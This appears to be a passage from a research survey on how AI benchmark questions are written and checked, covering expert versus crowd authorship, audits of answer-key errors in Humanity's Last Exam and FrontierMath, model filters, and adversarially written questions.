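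RoBERTa scored about 5 points lower on the guided groups' validated examples than on the baseline group's. A version trained only on MultiNLI also did worse on the guided examples, so training on data from the same group did not explain the gap. Surface clues were also less useful in the guided groups' examples, where RoBERTa was less accurate when given only the workers' sentences. This difference grew over the five rounds, though the growth was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Accuracy from the workers' sentences alone remained above chance in all three groups. Average PMI rose in the baseline group and fell in the other two.

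As in the trial by Nangia and colleagues, the harder examples caused more disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.709 for the baseline group, 0.655 for the second group and 0.640 for the chatroom group. Validators upheld 93.7% of the labels in the baseline group, 89.8% in the second group and 91.4% in the chatroom group. Parrish and colleagues doubt that faulty labels explain the lower model scores, because they tested the models only on examples whose label had majority support. But people also found the guided examples harder, and the study did not measure a human–model gap, so it is unclear how much of the 5-point difference was specific to models.

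Models trained on the guided data did no better than the baseline on examples from MultiNLI's other genres or on Adversarial NLI. HANS is a set of examples designed to catch models that assume a sentence is true whenever it reuses words from the text. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer thanked the judge. Models trained on guided data did do better on two of HANS's three categories after the linguists had introduced challenges about reusing words, but the gain was statistically reliable only for a model that had already trained on MultiNLI.

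The chatroom had no measurable effect on the examples but nearly doubled the linguists' workload, which was already 10 to 12 hours a week. Only about half the group took part, and the number of active members fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. Workers enjoyed the task about as much without it. Most of their questions were about whether a sentence met the conditions of a challenge, and the second group could ask those by email.

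A banned-word list removes only the clues that someone has thought to look for. In this trial the linguists had a well-studied task, years of published work on its flaws and a training set large enough to calculate PMI. A team writing a new benchmark of 200 chemistry questions would have none of these and would have to rely more on reading the items and running partial-input tests.

### Experts and crowd workers with the same brief

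No published trial appears to have compared benchmark questions written to the same brief by experts and by crowd workers. In both trials above, experts guided the crowd workers but did not write questions for comparison. Two other studies come closer to a direct comparison.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked language researchers to make small changes to existing test items that would usually reverse the right answer. Most of the wording stays the same, so a model that relies on surface clues will tend to give its old answer and be wrong. In one of the ten datasets, models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The writer of one review was "extremely tolerant" and felt sick by the end. In the edited version, the writer was "extremely amused" and felt happy.

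Crowd workers in an earlier study had edited the same reviews for the same purpose. Gardner and colleagues chose these reviews, and used the same model and training data, to allow a fair comparison. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the researchers' versions, while people did almost equally well on both. However, the paper's results table has no matching score for the crowd-edited reviews, so the drop shows the effect of editing, not of expertise. Editing an existing review is also a much smaller task than writing a new question.

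The paper still recommends that a dataset's makers do this work themselves. They know what the dataset is supposed to test, which can be hard to explain to crowd workers, and for most of the ten datasets each edit took one to three minutes. At that rate, about 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours.

Wallace and colleagues had crowd workers and eight experts, all language researchers, write examples about the same ten passages. The crowd workers wrote the training examples, and the researchers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, wrote 1,000 test examples. Crowd workers then checked the test examples, and the researchers dropped 21 because too few people chose the intended label. Models trained on the crowd-written examples scored slightly lower on the researchers' examples than on new crowd-written ones.

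This result does not by itself show that experts write harder questions. The researchers had set out to write challenging examples that covered many kinds of reasoning, while two of the three crowd groups were trying to earn bonuses by fooling a model. The models had also trained on earlier examples from the same crowd workers, and Geva and colleagues found that training on a writer's examples can by itself raise a model's score on that writer's new ones.

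Many benchmark makers cannot afford to have experts write every item. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recommends that experts at least review some crowd-written items, and cites the trial by Parrish and colleagues in support. It adds that their involvement can make a dataset narrower if they concentrate on a few features of language. For example, a linguist who rewards the use of relative clauses will get more of them, whether or not they are difficult for models.

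## Wrong answers in expert-written benchmarks

At least three groups have audited the answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark written by specialists and released in January 2025. Their estimates of the share of faulty questions range from about 15% to 29%, compared with the 6% to 9% that reviewers found in several sets written by crowd workers or copied from exams. These figures do not show that specialists make more mistakes than crowd workers, because HLE's makers collected questions in a way that favored questions with wrong answer keys, and each audit defined errors differently.

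### How HLE's makers collected the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, ran the Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) project. They wanted a test that would stay hard after the leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, describes how they invited submissions instead of hiring writers. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees. A prize pool of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

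About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors had to supply the answer and a detailed solution, and the answer could not be easy to find with a search engine.

Every question first had to pass a filter of four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), plus two more if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

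People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, with scores and suggestions for improvement. The organizers and reviewers chose the final questions from the about 6,000 that remained. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. The public set now has 2,500, and the makers keep a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

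The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) states that reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. Many submissions were so specialized that the organizers asked reviewers mainly to judge whether a question followed the guidelines. A biologist could see within five minutes that the hummingbird question is clear and that its answer is a single number, but confirming the number would require knowing that particular muscle or finding the right anatomy paper.

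After the release, the makers relied partly on the public to find the remaining errors. They offered rewards for error reports, checked each report and consulted the question's author when necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

### Why wrong keys pass a model filter

A model filter admits a question when the models' answers differ from the answer key, which can happen because either the models or the key is wrong. If someone submitted the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with Sydney as the answer, every leading model would answer Canberra, and the filter would admit the question as one that no model can solve. It would reject the question only if a model also answered Sydney.

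Suppose that 5% of 70,000 submissions have wrong answer keys and that nearly all of these pass the filter. They would then make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%. The share of wrong keys rises because the filter removes most of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones.

Let e be the share of submissions with wrong answer keys and r the share of all submissions that pass the filter. If nearly all the submissions with wrong keys pass, they make up about e / r of the remaining questions. For HLE, r is 13,000 / 70,000, or 0.186, so the filter would multiply the error rate by about 5.4. The table shows the share of wrong keys after filters of different strictness.

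| Wrong keys among submissions | If 50% of submissions pass | If 18.6% pass, as for HLE | If 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| 5% | 10% | 27% | 50% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. A stronger model solves more of the sound questions, so the filter removes more of them, while questions with wrong answer keys pass as easily as before. Filtering the same submissions with current models would leave a smaller set with a higher share of errors.

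The calculation for HLE is uncertain because contributors could change a question that the models had solved and try again, so the number of attempts may exceed the number of different questions. The guidelines encouraged such changes, for example adding more answer options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If the 70,000 attempts involved only 26,000 different questions, a 5% error rate would mean 1,300 wrong answer keys, or 10% of the questions that passed.

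Retries can also create errors. A writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails may stop at a version where the last change made the answer key wrong. The writer sees only that the models' answers no longer match the key, which is the result they wanted.

GPQA's difficulty requirement could also let in wrong answer keys, but the diamond subset generally required two specialists to agree, which removes many of them. HLE had a strict difficulty requirement but no comparable test of agreement before questions reached the candidate stage.

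Such a test would have been expensive. At GPQA's pay rate of nearly $100 an hour, one hour of a specialist's time for each of the 13,000 questions would have cost about $1.3 million, more than twice HLE's prize pool. Checking only the 6,000 candidates would have cost about $600,000. The organizers would also have had to find specialists in very narrow fields for many of the questions.

### Two estimates for biology and chemistry

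FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong. In July 2025 it published an audit that combined human review with AI analysis. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

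Comparing answers with the literature works well for finding claims that published papers contradict, but less well for checking answers that come from a contributor's own unpublished experiments. A "misleading" answer is also not always wrong. FutureHouse had an interest in the result, because a literature-search agent will look better on a test where the published answer is the correct one. HLE's makers had the opposite interest, since a high error rate would damage their benchmark.

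The makers' own audits produced lower figures. The *Nature* version describes two main rounds of 200 questions each before the release. Students from leading US universities solved the questions in full, then discussed any suspected errors with the organizers and the question writers until they all agreed. The first round showed which kinds of questions tended to be faulty, such as those that had open-ended answers, depended on rounded numbers or came from contributors whose submissions reviewers often rejected. The organizers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set and then audited a new sample. Their final estimate of the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%.

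Phan and colleagues give the same rate in the preprint but describe a sample of 300 questions checked by expert reviewers. The sample size makes little difference, since the margin of error would be about five points with 200 questions and four with 300. The reviewers' expertise matters more, because a strong student can find a calculation mistake but may not know that a claim about a rare disease is out of date. An audit by students could therefore miss errors that a specialist would notice.

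After FutureHouse published its results, the benchmark's makers organized a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers per question. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single reviewer dissented. The choice of rule therefore accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the makers' estimate and FutureHouse's.

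The makers argue that one dissenting expert is not enough to show that an answer is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others did not, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was valid. Reviewers also make mistakes. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of the sound questions, about 14% of those questions will draw at least one objection. Counting every question with an objection as an error therefore exaggerates the number of errors.

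Discussion until everyone agrees can leave a wrong answer in place, because the author has usually thought about the question for longer than anyone else and may talk the reviewers out of a valid objection. GPQA's validators were less exposed to this influence because they answered before they saw the answer key.

Some of the makers' other arguments are weaker. They say that HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' hands-on research, which outsiders may be unable to find in the literature. Such an answer may well be right, but when a model disagrees with it, nobody else can tell whether the model or the contributor is mistaken. The makers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the given options, and that some outside reviewers misunderstood this and looked for a source that proved the answer. This is a fair reply if the question is explicitly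 worded that way, but otherwise a reviewer's confusion is evidence that the wording is unclear.

### An attempt to check every question

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 public questions. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question's problem, answer and written solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged because they found no fault in either the problem or the answer.

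Two independent teams of specialists each proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable. Models suggested other corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose among the proposals or combined them. Each revision had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The group revised 1,143 questions this way and classified the remaining 689 as uncertain.

The reviewing group judged the answer keys valid in about half of the 1,832 questions outside the first group, which make up 73% of the benchmark. Some of these questions needed a correction only to the written solution, which models do not see during a test and which does not affect their scores. For example, a contributor may have given the right number but left a step out of the derivation.

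The uncertain questions may still be correct. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought specialists could settle what was correct. They set aside questions in other fields if they could not verify them. Among the engineering and humanities questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers marked most answers as uncertain rather than wrong. They reached a verdict more often in mathematics, where they judged 37% of such answers wrong, and in biology and medicine, where they judged 38% wrong.

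The published scores can be used to estimate how many corrections could have affected a model's result. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on text-only questions with a corrected problem or answer, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the full-set gain came only from the corrected questions, they made up 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the set. The scores of four other models also give 26%, and those of the remaining two give 24% and 29%. If the same share applies to questions with images, the group changed the problem or answer in about 650 of the 2,500 questions, and only the solution in the other 490 or so that it revised.

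Even the 26% includes questions whose problem statement was corrected but whose answer stayed the same, so it is not the share of wrong answer keys. In computer science, 95% of the faults in problem statements involved notation or formatting. The 26% also excludes the uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong keys.

Some corrections were more open to dispute than others. The answer key for an algebraic geometry question gave a formula that failed when the group tried it on small cases. Another question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and its key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nucleus of that nerve. A chemistry question gave inconsistent molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions.

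A question on speculative decoding is harder to settle. In this technique, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. The answer in the original key was less than 100%, on the grounds that the two models run different routines on the graphics chip and their rounding errors differ slightly. The group changed the answer to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics of the technique. An engineer who has tried this might still prefer the original answer, because the wording didn't make clear whether the question was about the algorithm or about a real computer.

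### What the corrections did to scores

Zhai and colleagues report a gain of 7 to 10 points on the full benchmark and 30 to 40 points on the questions with a corrected problem or answer. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five of the models they tested. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that 26% of the questions had such a correction.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected version | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after | Other questions (calculated) |
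|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 | 24 |

The corrections raised every model's score, so the original HLE had understated their accuracy, but the order of these five did not change. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, gained 8.2 points, about as much as its competitors, so the corrections show no sign of favoring it.

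The last two columns show that most of the models scored higher on the repaired questions than on those that had needed no repair. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly and about 24% of the others.

The model filter is one likely reason. An easy question could get into HLE only if its key was wrong, so correcting a wrong key can leave an easy question. The group also used models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, which may have made the new keys more likely to match models' answers. Specialists made the final decisions, but a correct answer that no model gives would have been harder for them to find. Finally, the questions in the last column include the uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong keys that lower the scores.

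If most of the effect comes from the filter, the corrected scores are simply more accurate, but if much of it comes from the use of models in the repairs, they are somewhat too high. An independent group could test this by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer.

Wrong answer keys can also make models look more overconfident than they are. Researchers ask a model how sure it is of each answer and compare this with how often it is right. If a model is 90% sure of each answer in a group and gets half of them right, its confidence is 40 points too high. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports calibration errors, which summarize such gaps, of more than 70% for most models. When a model confidently gives the right answer but the key is wrong, that also adds to the calibration error.

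On the questions with corrected problems or answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. On the full set, its error fell from 45% to 36%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 56% to 49%. Faulty questions therefore explain some of the apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained after the corrections.

A model's confidence may also help reviewers find badly worded questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points. The method is less useful for finding a wrong answer key to a clear question. A model asked for the capital of Australia will be confident in its answer even if the key is wrong.

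### Errors in FrontierMath

Like HLE, FrontierMath is a specialist-written benchmark with a high error rate. It consists of difficult, original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, wrote in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but allowed for errors in 10% to be cautious.

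The actual figure was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a thorough human review, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

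FrontierMath problems at all levels of difficulty had errors, but the hardest were more difficult to correct. In the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed 5. In the fourth tier, made up of research-level problems, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7. The share of problems with errors was slightly lower in the fourth tier (38% against 43%), but the share removed was about eight times as high.

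Even careful specialists make so many mistakes partly because solutions are long. If a mathematician has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, a 50-step solution has about a 39% chance of at least one. Not every slip changes the final answer, and a good mathematician checks the work, but a reviewer who follows the written solution can easily miss a slip the author missed. Solving the problem independently is a better test, but it may take the reviewer as long as it took the author.

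Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems so that developers cannot train models on the rest, but this also prevents most mathematicians from finding errors in the unpublished ones. Anyone could examine HLE's public questions, so FutureHouse and Alibaba were able to audit them.

The errors also affect what researchers can conclude from unsolved problems. When Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of current models, it subtracted 10% for errors from the rest and concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach. Models had solved 57% by then. If 42% of the problems were faulty and models could never match the answer key on those, only 58% were solvable, and models had already solved nearly all of them. This is an extreme case, since some of the errors were probably small and didn't change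 the expected answer. But many of the problems that looked too hard for AI may have gone unsolved because of errors that would have stopped anyone from matching the key.

### Comparing error rates

The table puts these figures next to error rates for some of the other benchmarks discussed so far.

| Benchmark | Writers | What reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, all subjects | Specialists | Disagreement that remained after discussion | 15.4% |
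| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Specialists | Disagreement among several reviewers | About 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | Specialists | Answers that published research showed to be wrong or misleading | About 29% |
| HLE, text-only questions | Specialists | Problems or answers that Zhai and colleagues revised | About 26% (calculated) |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians | Errors that led to a correction or removal | 42% |
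| GPQA diamond | Specialists | Later experts' disagreement with the writer | 3.5% |
| GSM8K | Contractors | Faulty questions found in an earlier revision | 8.8% |
| MMLU | Mostly exam writers | Any fault, including unclear wording and copying errors | 6.5% |
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | No unique answer, or an answer the researchers disputed | 6.1% |
| SNLI | Crowd workers | Labels that a majority of five people did not support | 6.8% |

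The crowd workers in the table had much easier tasks than the mathematicians, so their lower error rates do not show that they are more reliable. A SQuAD writer only had to highlight a phrase in a paragraph, while a FrontierMath author had to solve a problem that might take other researchers days. Crowd workers could not write such problems, so their error rate on them is unknown.

The reviewers also looked for different things. FrontierMath's 42% includes every error that led to a change, but HLE's 15.4% excludes objections that reviewers withdrew after talking to the author. SNLI's figure comes from a vote among ordinary readers, who could all have overlooked the same problem. GPQA's later reviewers knew the intended answers.

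The number of errors found in a benchmark depends at least as much on how hard people look as on how they define an error. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems before its review and had dealt with errors in 42% afterward, although the authors and most of the problems were the same. SQuAD's makers read only a small sample of its questions, a much lighter check than several rounds of review by specialists and strong models. A similar review of SQuAD might find more errors, but probably not many more, since anyone can compare its answers with the source paragraph.

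Comparing HLE with the GPQA diamond subset is more informative, because specialists wrote both to test graduate-level knowledge. GPQA's makers spent most of their money on validation, while HLE's makers offered prizes and covered far more subjects. Reviewers found errors in 3.5% of the diamond questions, and even twice that rate would be less than half the lowest estimate for HLE. This gap is consistent with validation removing many of the errors that difficult questions tend to contain, but the subjects and audits also differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from validation.

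HLE's error rate is also a poor measure of how often its contributors made mistakes. Under the simple model of the filter described above, if the later human review removed no errors, wrong keys in 3% to 5.5% of submissions would produce the 15% to 29% error rates that the audits found. The initial rate would have to be higher if many attempts were retries of the same question or if the review did remove errors, but the contributors may still have been considerably more accurate than the published questions suggest.

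HLE's makers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. Scores from different dates will then be comparable only if researchers report which version they used. This also applies to FrontierMath, where the same model can score differently on the first and second versions.

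## Who writes the questions and how hard models find them

When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than one question in seven correctly. Specialists wrote HLE, but the low scores don't establish that specialists write harder questions than other people, because HLE also differed from older benchmarks in other ways that could each lower scores. Its model filter had removed most of the questions that models could answer, many of its subjects were obscure, and three quarters of its questions were not multiple choice.

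### What the filter did to Humanity's Last Exam

According to HLE's records, about four fifths of specialists' attempts to write questions that the models couldn't answer failed, even though the contributors were competing for prizes and knew that their questions had to pass this filter. Some of the failed attempts were early versions of questions that later passed.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) at release were "partially by design". GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, and all four had been used to filter the questions. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so guessing at random on those and leaving the rest blank would score at most about 4.8% on average. GPT-4o probably did worse than chance because the filter had selected questions on which models choose a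 wrong option.

The models used to filter the questions scored above zero in the final test because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that solves a question half the time may fail it when the contributor submits it, then solve it in the final test. Phan and colleagues left such questions in, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

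The questions were also hard for models that were not used to filter them. Grok 2 scored 3.0%. The difficulty therefore isn't due only to weaknesses peculiar to the four models used in the filter, although models of the same generation may share many weaknesses. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4%.

### Hard texts and easy texts

To see whether the subject matter makes questions harder, researchers can keep the kind of writer the same and change the text. Sugawara and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, gave Mechanical Turk workers passages from seven sources:

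- children's stories
- books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library
- articles from the magazine *Slate*
- the school exams in RACE
- graduate and law school admission exams
- Wikipedia articles on science
- Wikipedia articles on the arts

Workers first had to answer at least four of five exam questions correctly and write two sample questions. About the top half of those who wrote samples could continue, and they earned $2 for each four-option question they wrote. The researchers collected 620 questions from each source. They measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models.

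The children's stories had the largest gap between human and model accuracy, even though difficult passages were expected to produce difficult questions. On items where two validators both agreed with the writer, the gap was 21.1 points for the stories, 14.8 for the admission exams and 11.0 for *Slate*. Longer passages and rarer words did not make questions harder for models either.

In one of the children's stories, a boy called Tony comes home to a surprise party that his parents arranged by calling his friends' parents. A worker asked who was invited and by whom. The options differ only in who did the inviting (Tony or his parents) and who was invited (the friends, the friends' parents or both). The words are all easy, but the reader has to keep track of who invited whom.

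The text did seem to affect people, who tended to do better on questions about easy passages than on those about *Slate* articles or Gutenberg books. The models showed no such pattern. On the ordinary *Slate* questions, the strongest model scored 88.9% and people scored 84.9%. A small gap between human and model scores can therefore reflect text that is hard for people as well as questions that are easy for models.

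The kind of reasoning a question required better predicted how hard it was for models. Sugawara and colleagues labeled 980 questions by the reasoning they required, and those about numbers, logic, or place and time were more common among the questions that were hard for models. But when they measured difficulty by human accuracy, no kind of reasoning was significantly harder than the others.

These results apply to questions that come with a passage. Subject matter may still be important when a model has to supply the knowledge itself, as in HLE. Models mostly failed the riddles from small language communities, even though volunteers without credentials wrote them, which suggests that subject matter can make a large difference.

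### Writing against a live model

The same study tested a stricter way of collecting questions. The researchers randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions or questions that UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, would answer incorrectly. In the second group, the model answered each question immediately. If it was wrong, the researchers accepted the question and paid the worker a $1 bonus. Otherwise the worker could try again, and after three attempts could submit the question anyway.

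Max Bartolo and colleagues proposed this method for reading-comprehension questions in 2020, and Adversarial NLI used it for natural language inference. It works like HLE's filter, except that workers face a single model and can give up after three failed attempts.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the questions that passed validation.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions written to fool UnifiedQA | Drop |
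|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0 | 85.7 | 3.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 72.4 | 27.1 | 45.3 |
| DeBERTa, the strongest other model | 87.2 | 73.8 | 13.4 |
| Average of eight models, without UnifiedQA | 81.6 | 67.4 | 14.2 |

UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 45 points and DeBERTa's by 13, so less than a third of the drop carried over to the stronger model. Most of the apparent difficulty was specific to the model the workers were trying to fool. Still, the gap between people and the eight other models rose considerably, from 7.5 to 18.3 points. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, expert feedback widened RoBERTa's gap by only 3.5 points across all sampled items. The passages and models were different, but writing against a live model seems to have added more difficulty than expert feedback did.

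Most of the workers' success could have come from having several tries rather than from skill. UnifiedQA answered 27.6% of the ordinary questions wrong. If attempts are roughly independent, a worker who learned nothing about the model and wrote up to three ordinary questions would get a wrong answer from it about 62% of the time (1 − 0.724³). Of the workers' questions that passed validation, UnifiedQA answered about 73% wrong.

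The tactics the workers did learn made their questions less varied. Those writing against UnifiedQA tended to write generic questions such as "Which of the following is correct?" Questions beginning "How many" were also more common among the hard ones, probably because workers noticed that numbers often fooled the model. Sugawara and colleagues cite similar findings for questions about Wikipedia articles. A set of such questions can be hard without covering much of reading comprehension.

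The method also slightly reduced the share of questions that passed validation, from 92.0% to 88.7%. Validation was lenient because a question passed if either of two validators chose the writer's answer. If both validators guessed at random among four options, a question would pass 44% of the time.

Quiz writers can plan questions to fool a model more deliberately than crowd workers can. One did so with the question about Ryūnosuke Akutagawa, which the model answered with "Dostoyevsky". Few crowd workers could write that question. But one example doesn't show how often quiz writers succeed where crowd workers fail, or whether a stronger system would make the same mistake.

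### Questions that a model wrote

Replacing the human author with a model also changed the difficulty. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model from OpenAI, recreate parts of two crowdsourced reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. CondaQA's questions are about what a negative statement implies, such as whether a man could still play his guitar after a fire destroyed nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car.

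GPT-4 Turbo did badly with instructions based on those given to the crowd workers, so the researchers wrote new ones. The model produced eight questions for each passage, and further calls to a model checked them in turn until one met the requirements. For CondaQA, the checks included whether the question was about the negative statement and had a suitable kind of answer.

72.8% of the CondaQA-style questions and 88.7% of the DROP-style ones followed the original guidelines. In a pilot, all 16 questions produced with the final DROP instructions had been valid, so a small check by a benchmark's creator can overestimate how many questions are valid.

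The researchers also had the model edit passages and questions to make closely related variants. For CondaQA, the model might edit a passage to say that the fire destroyed the guitar too, which changes the answer. A model that understands the passage should get every variant in the group right. On the original CondaQA, o3-mini answered 72.4% of the questions correctly but got every variant right in only 45.9% of the groups. People scored 91.9% and 81.6% on the same two measures.

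Sixteen language researchers then compared human-written and generated material, judging how well it followed the guidelines. They generally preferred the generated edits, and Gill and colleagues think this was because those edits were simpler and so followed the guidelines more closely. Yet the human-written edits were harder for models, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. The reviewers were qualified to spot a badly made edit, but their preference did not predict which version would be harder for models.

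The generated edits were easier than both the crowd workers' edits in CondaQA and the researchers' edits in DROP, so the result does not show that expertise made the human versions harder. DROP's human-written questions may also have been harder because the dataset's original makers accepted only questions that BiDAF, an early reading model, could not answer, while the generated questions were not filtered this way. The effect of this filter may have been small, since BiDAF was far weaker than the models in the study.

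Gill and colleagues could have told the model to write harder questions, but expected this to take a lot of human work because models could not yet reliably check their own questions and answers. The model they used is now more than two years old, and a newer one might do better.

### How long expert-made difficulty lasts

GPQA's questions are still hard for people outside the field, but by September 2026 the best model had chosen the answer marked correct on 95% of the diamond subset. The benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes well between the leading models.

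Models' scores on HLE also rose quickly. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. When Zhai and colleagues tested models in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 40.4% over five attempts at each text-only question. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Gemini 3, perhaps because that test used a different version of the model or different settings. The forecast was therefore only slightly too optimistic, and wrong answer keys account for part of the shortfall.

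Scores also changed a lot between versions of one developer's model. On the original questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.0%. All these models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so their scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Peer review was slower. *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* on 29 January 2026, about a year after the benchmark's release, when the best scores were several times as high as o1's.

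On MMLU, which had no model filter, the best score took a little over three years to rise from 43.9% to 90%. HLE's best scores rose by about 30 points in a little over a year. The comparison isn't fair, because AI developers were spending far more by 2025 and the scores started at different levels. But a filter makes a rapid early rise likely. It removes the questions that current models can answer, but it doesn't measure how far the remaining questions are beyond those models. The remaining questions will range from those that need a much better model to those that need only one more reliable step in the reasoning.

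The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the questions written to fool UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA answered 27.1% of them correctly, while DeBERTa, which already existed when the researchers ran the study, answered 73.8% correctly. A low score soon after release is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark will stay hard. A benchmark's makers can get better evidence by testing the questions on a model that was not used to filter them, preferably a much stronger one if they can get access to it.

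### Simple questions that models sometimes miss

In November 2026, a team at Google released a benchmark whose questions require no special knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

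The researchers wrote the original prompts themselves. They first assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from published lists of model failures, elementary reasoning exams, and posts on X and Reddit in which users showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They used this set to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new prompts for each skill. Every prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

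The researchers also filtered prompts by testing them on five models, keeping a prompt only if at least one model gave at least one wrong answer in four attempts. This filter was much less strict than HLE's. If each model answers a prompt correctly 97% of the time and the attempts are independent, the prompt has about a 46% chance of passing, because only one of the 20 answers has to be wrong. HLE's filter would almost never admit such a question, because nearly all the models would have to fail.

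The finished benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Given four attempts per prompt, all five solved every prompt at least once. But when a family counted only if the model answered all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Some smaller models did far worse, and the lowest score among 12 selected models was 18.6%.

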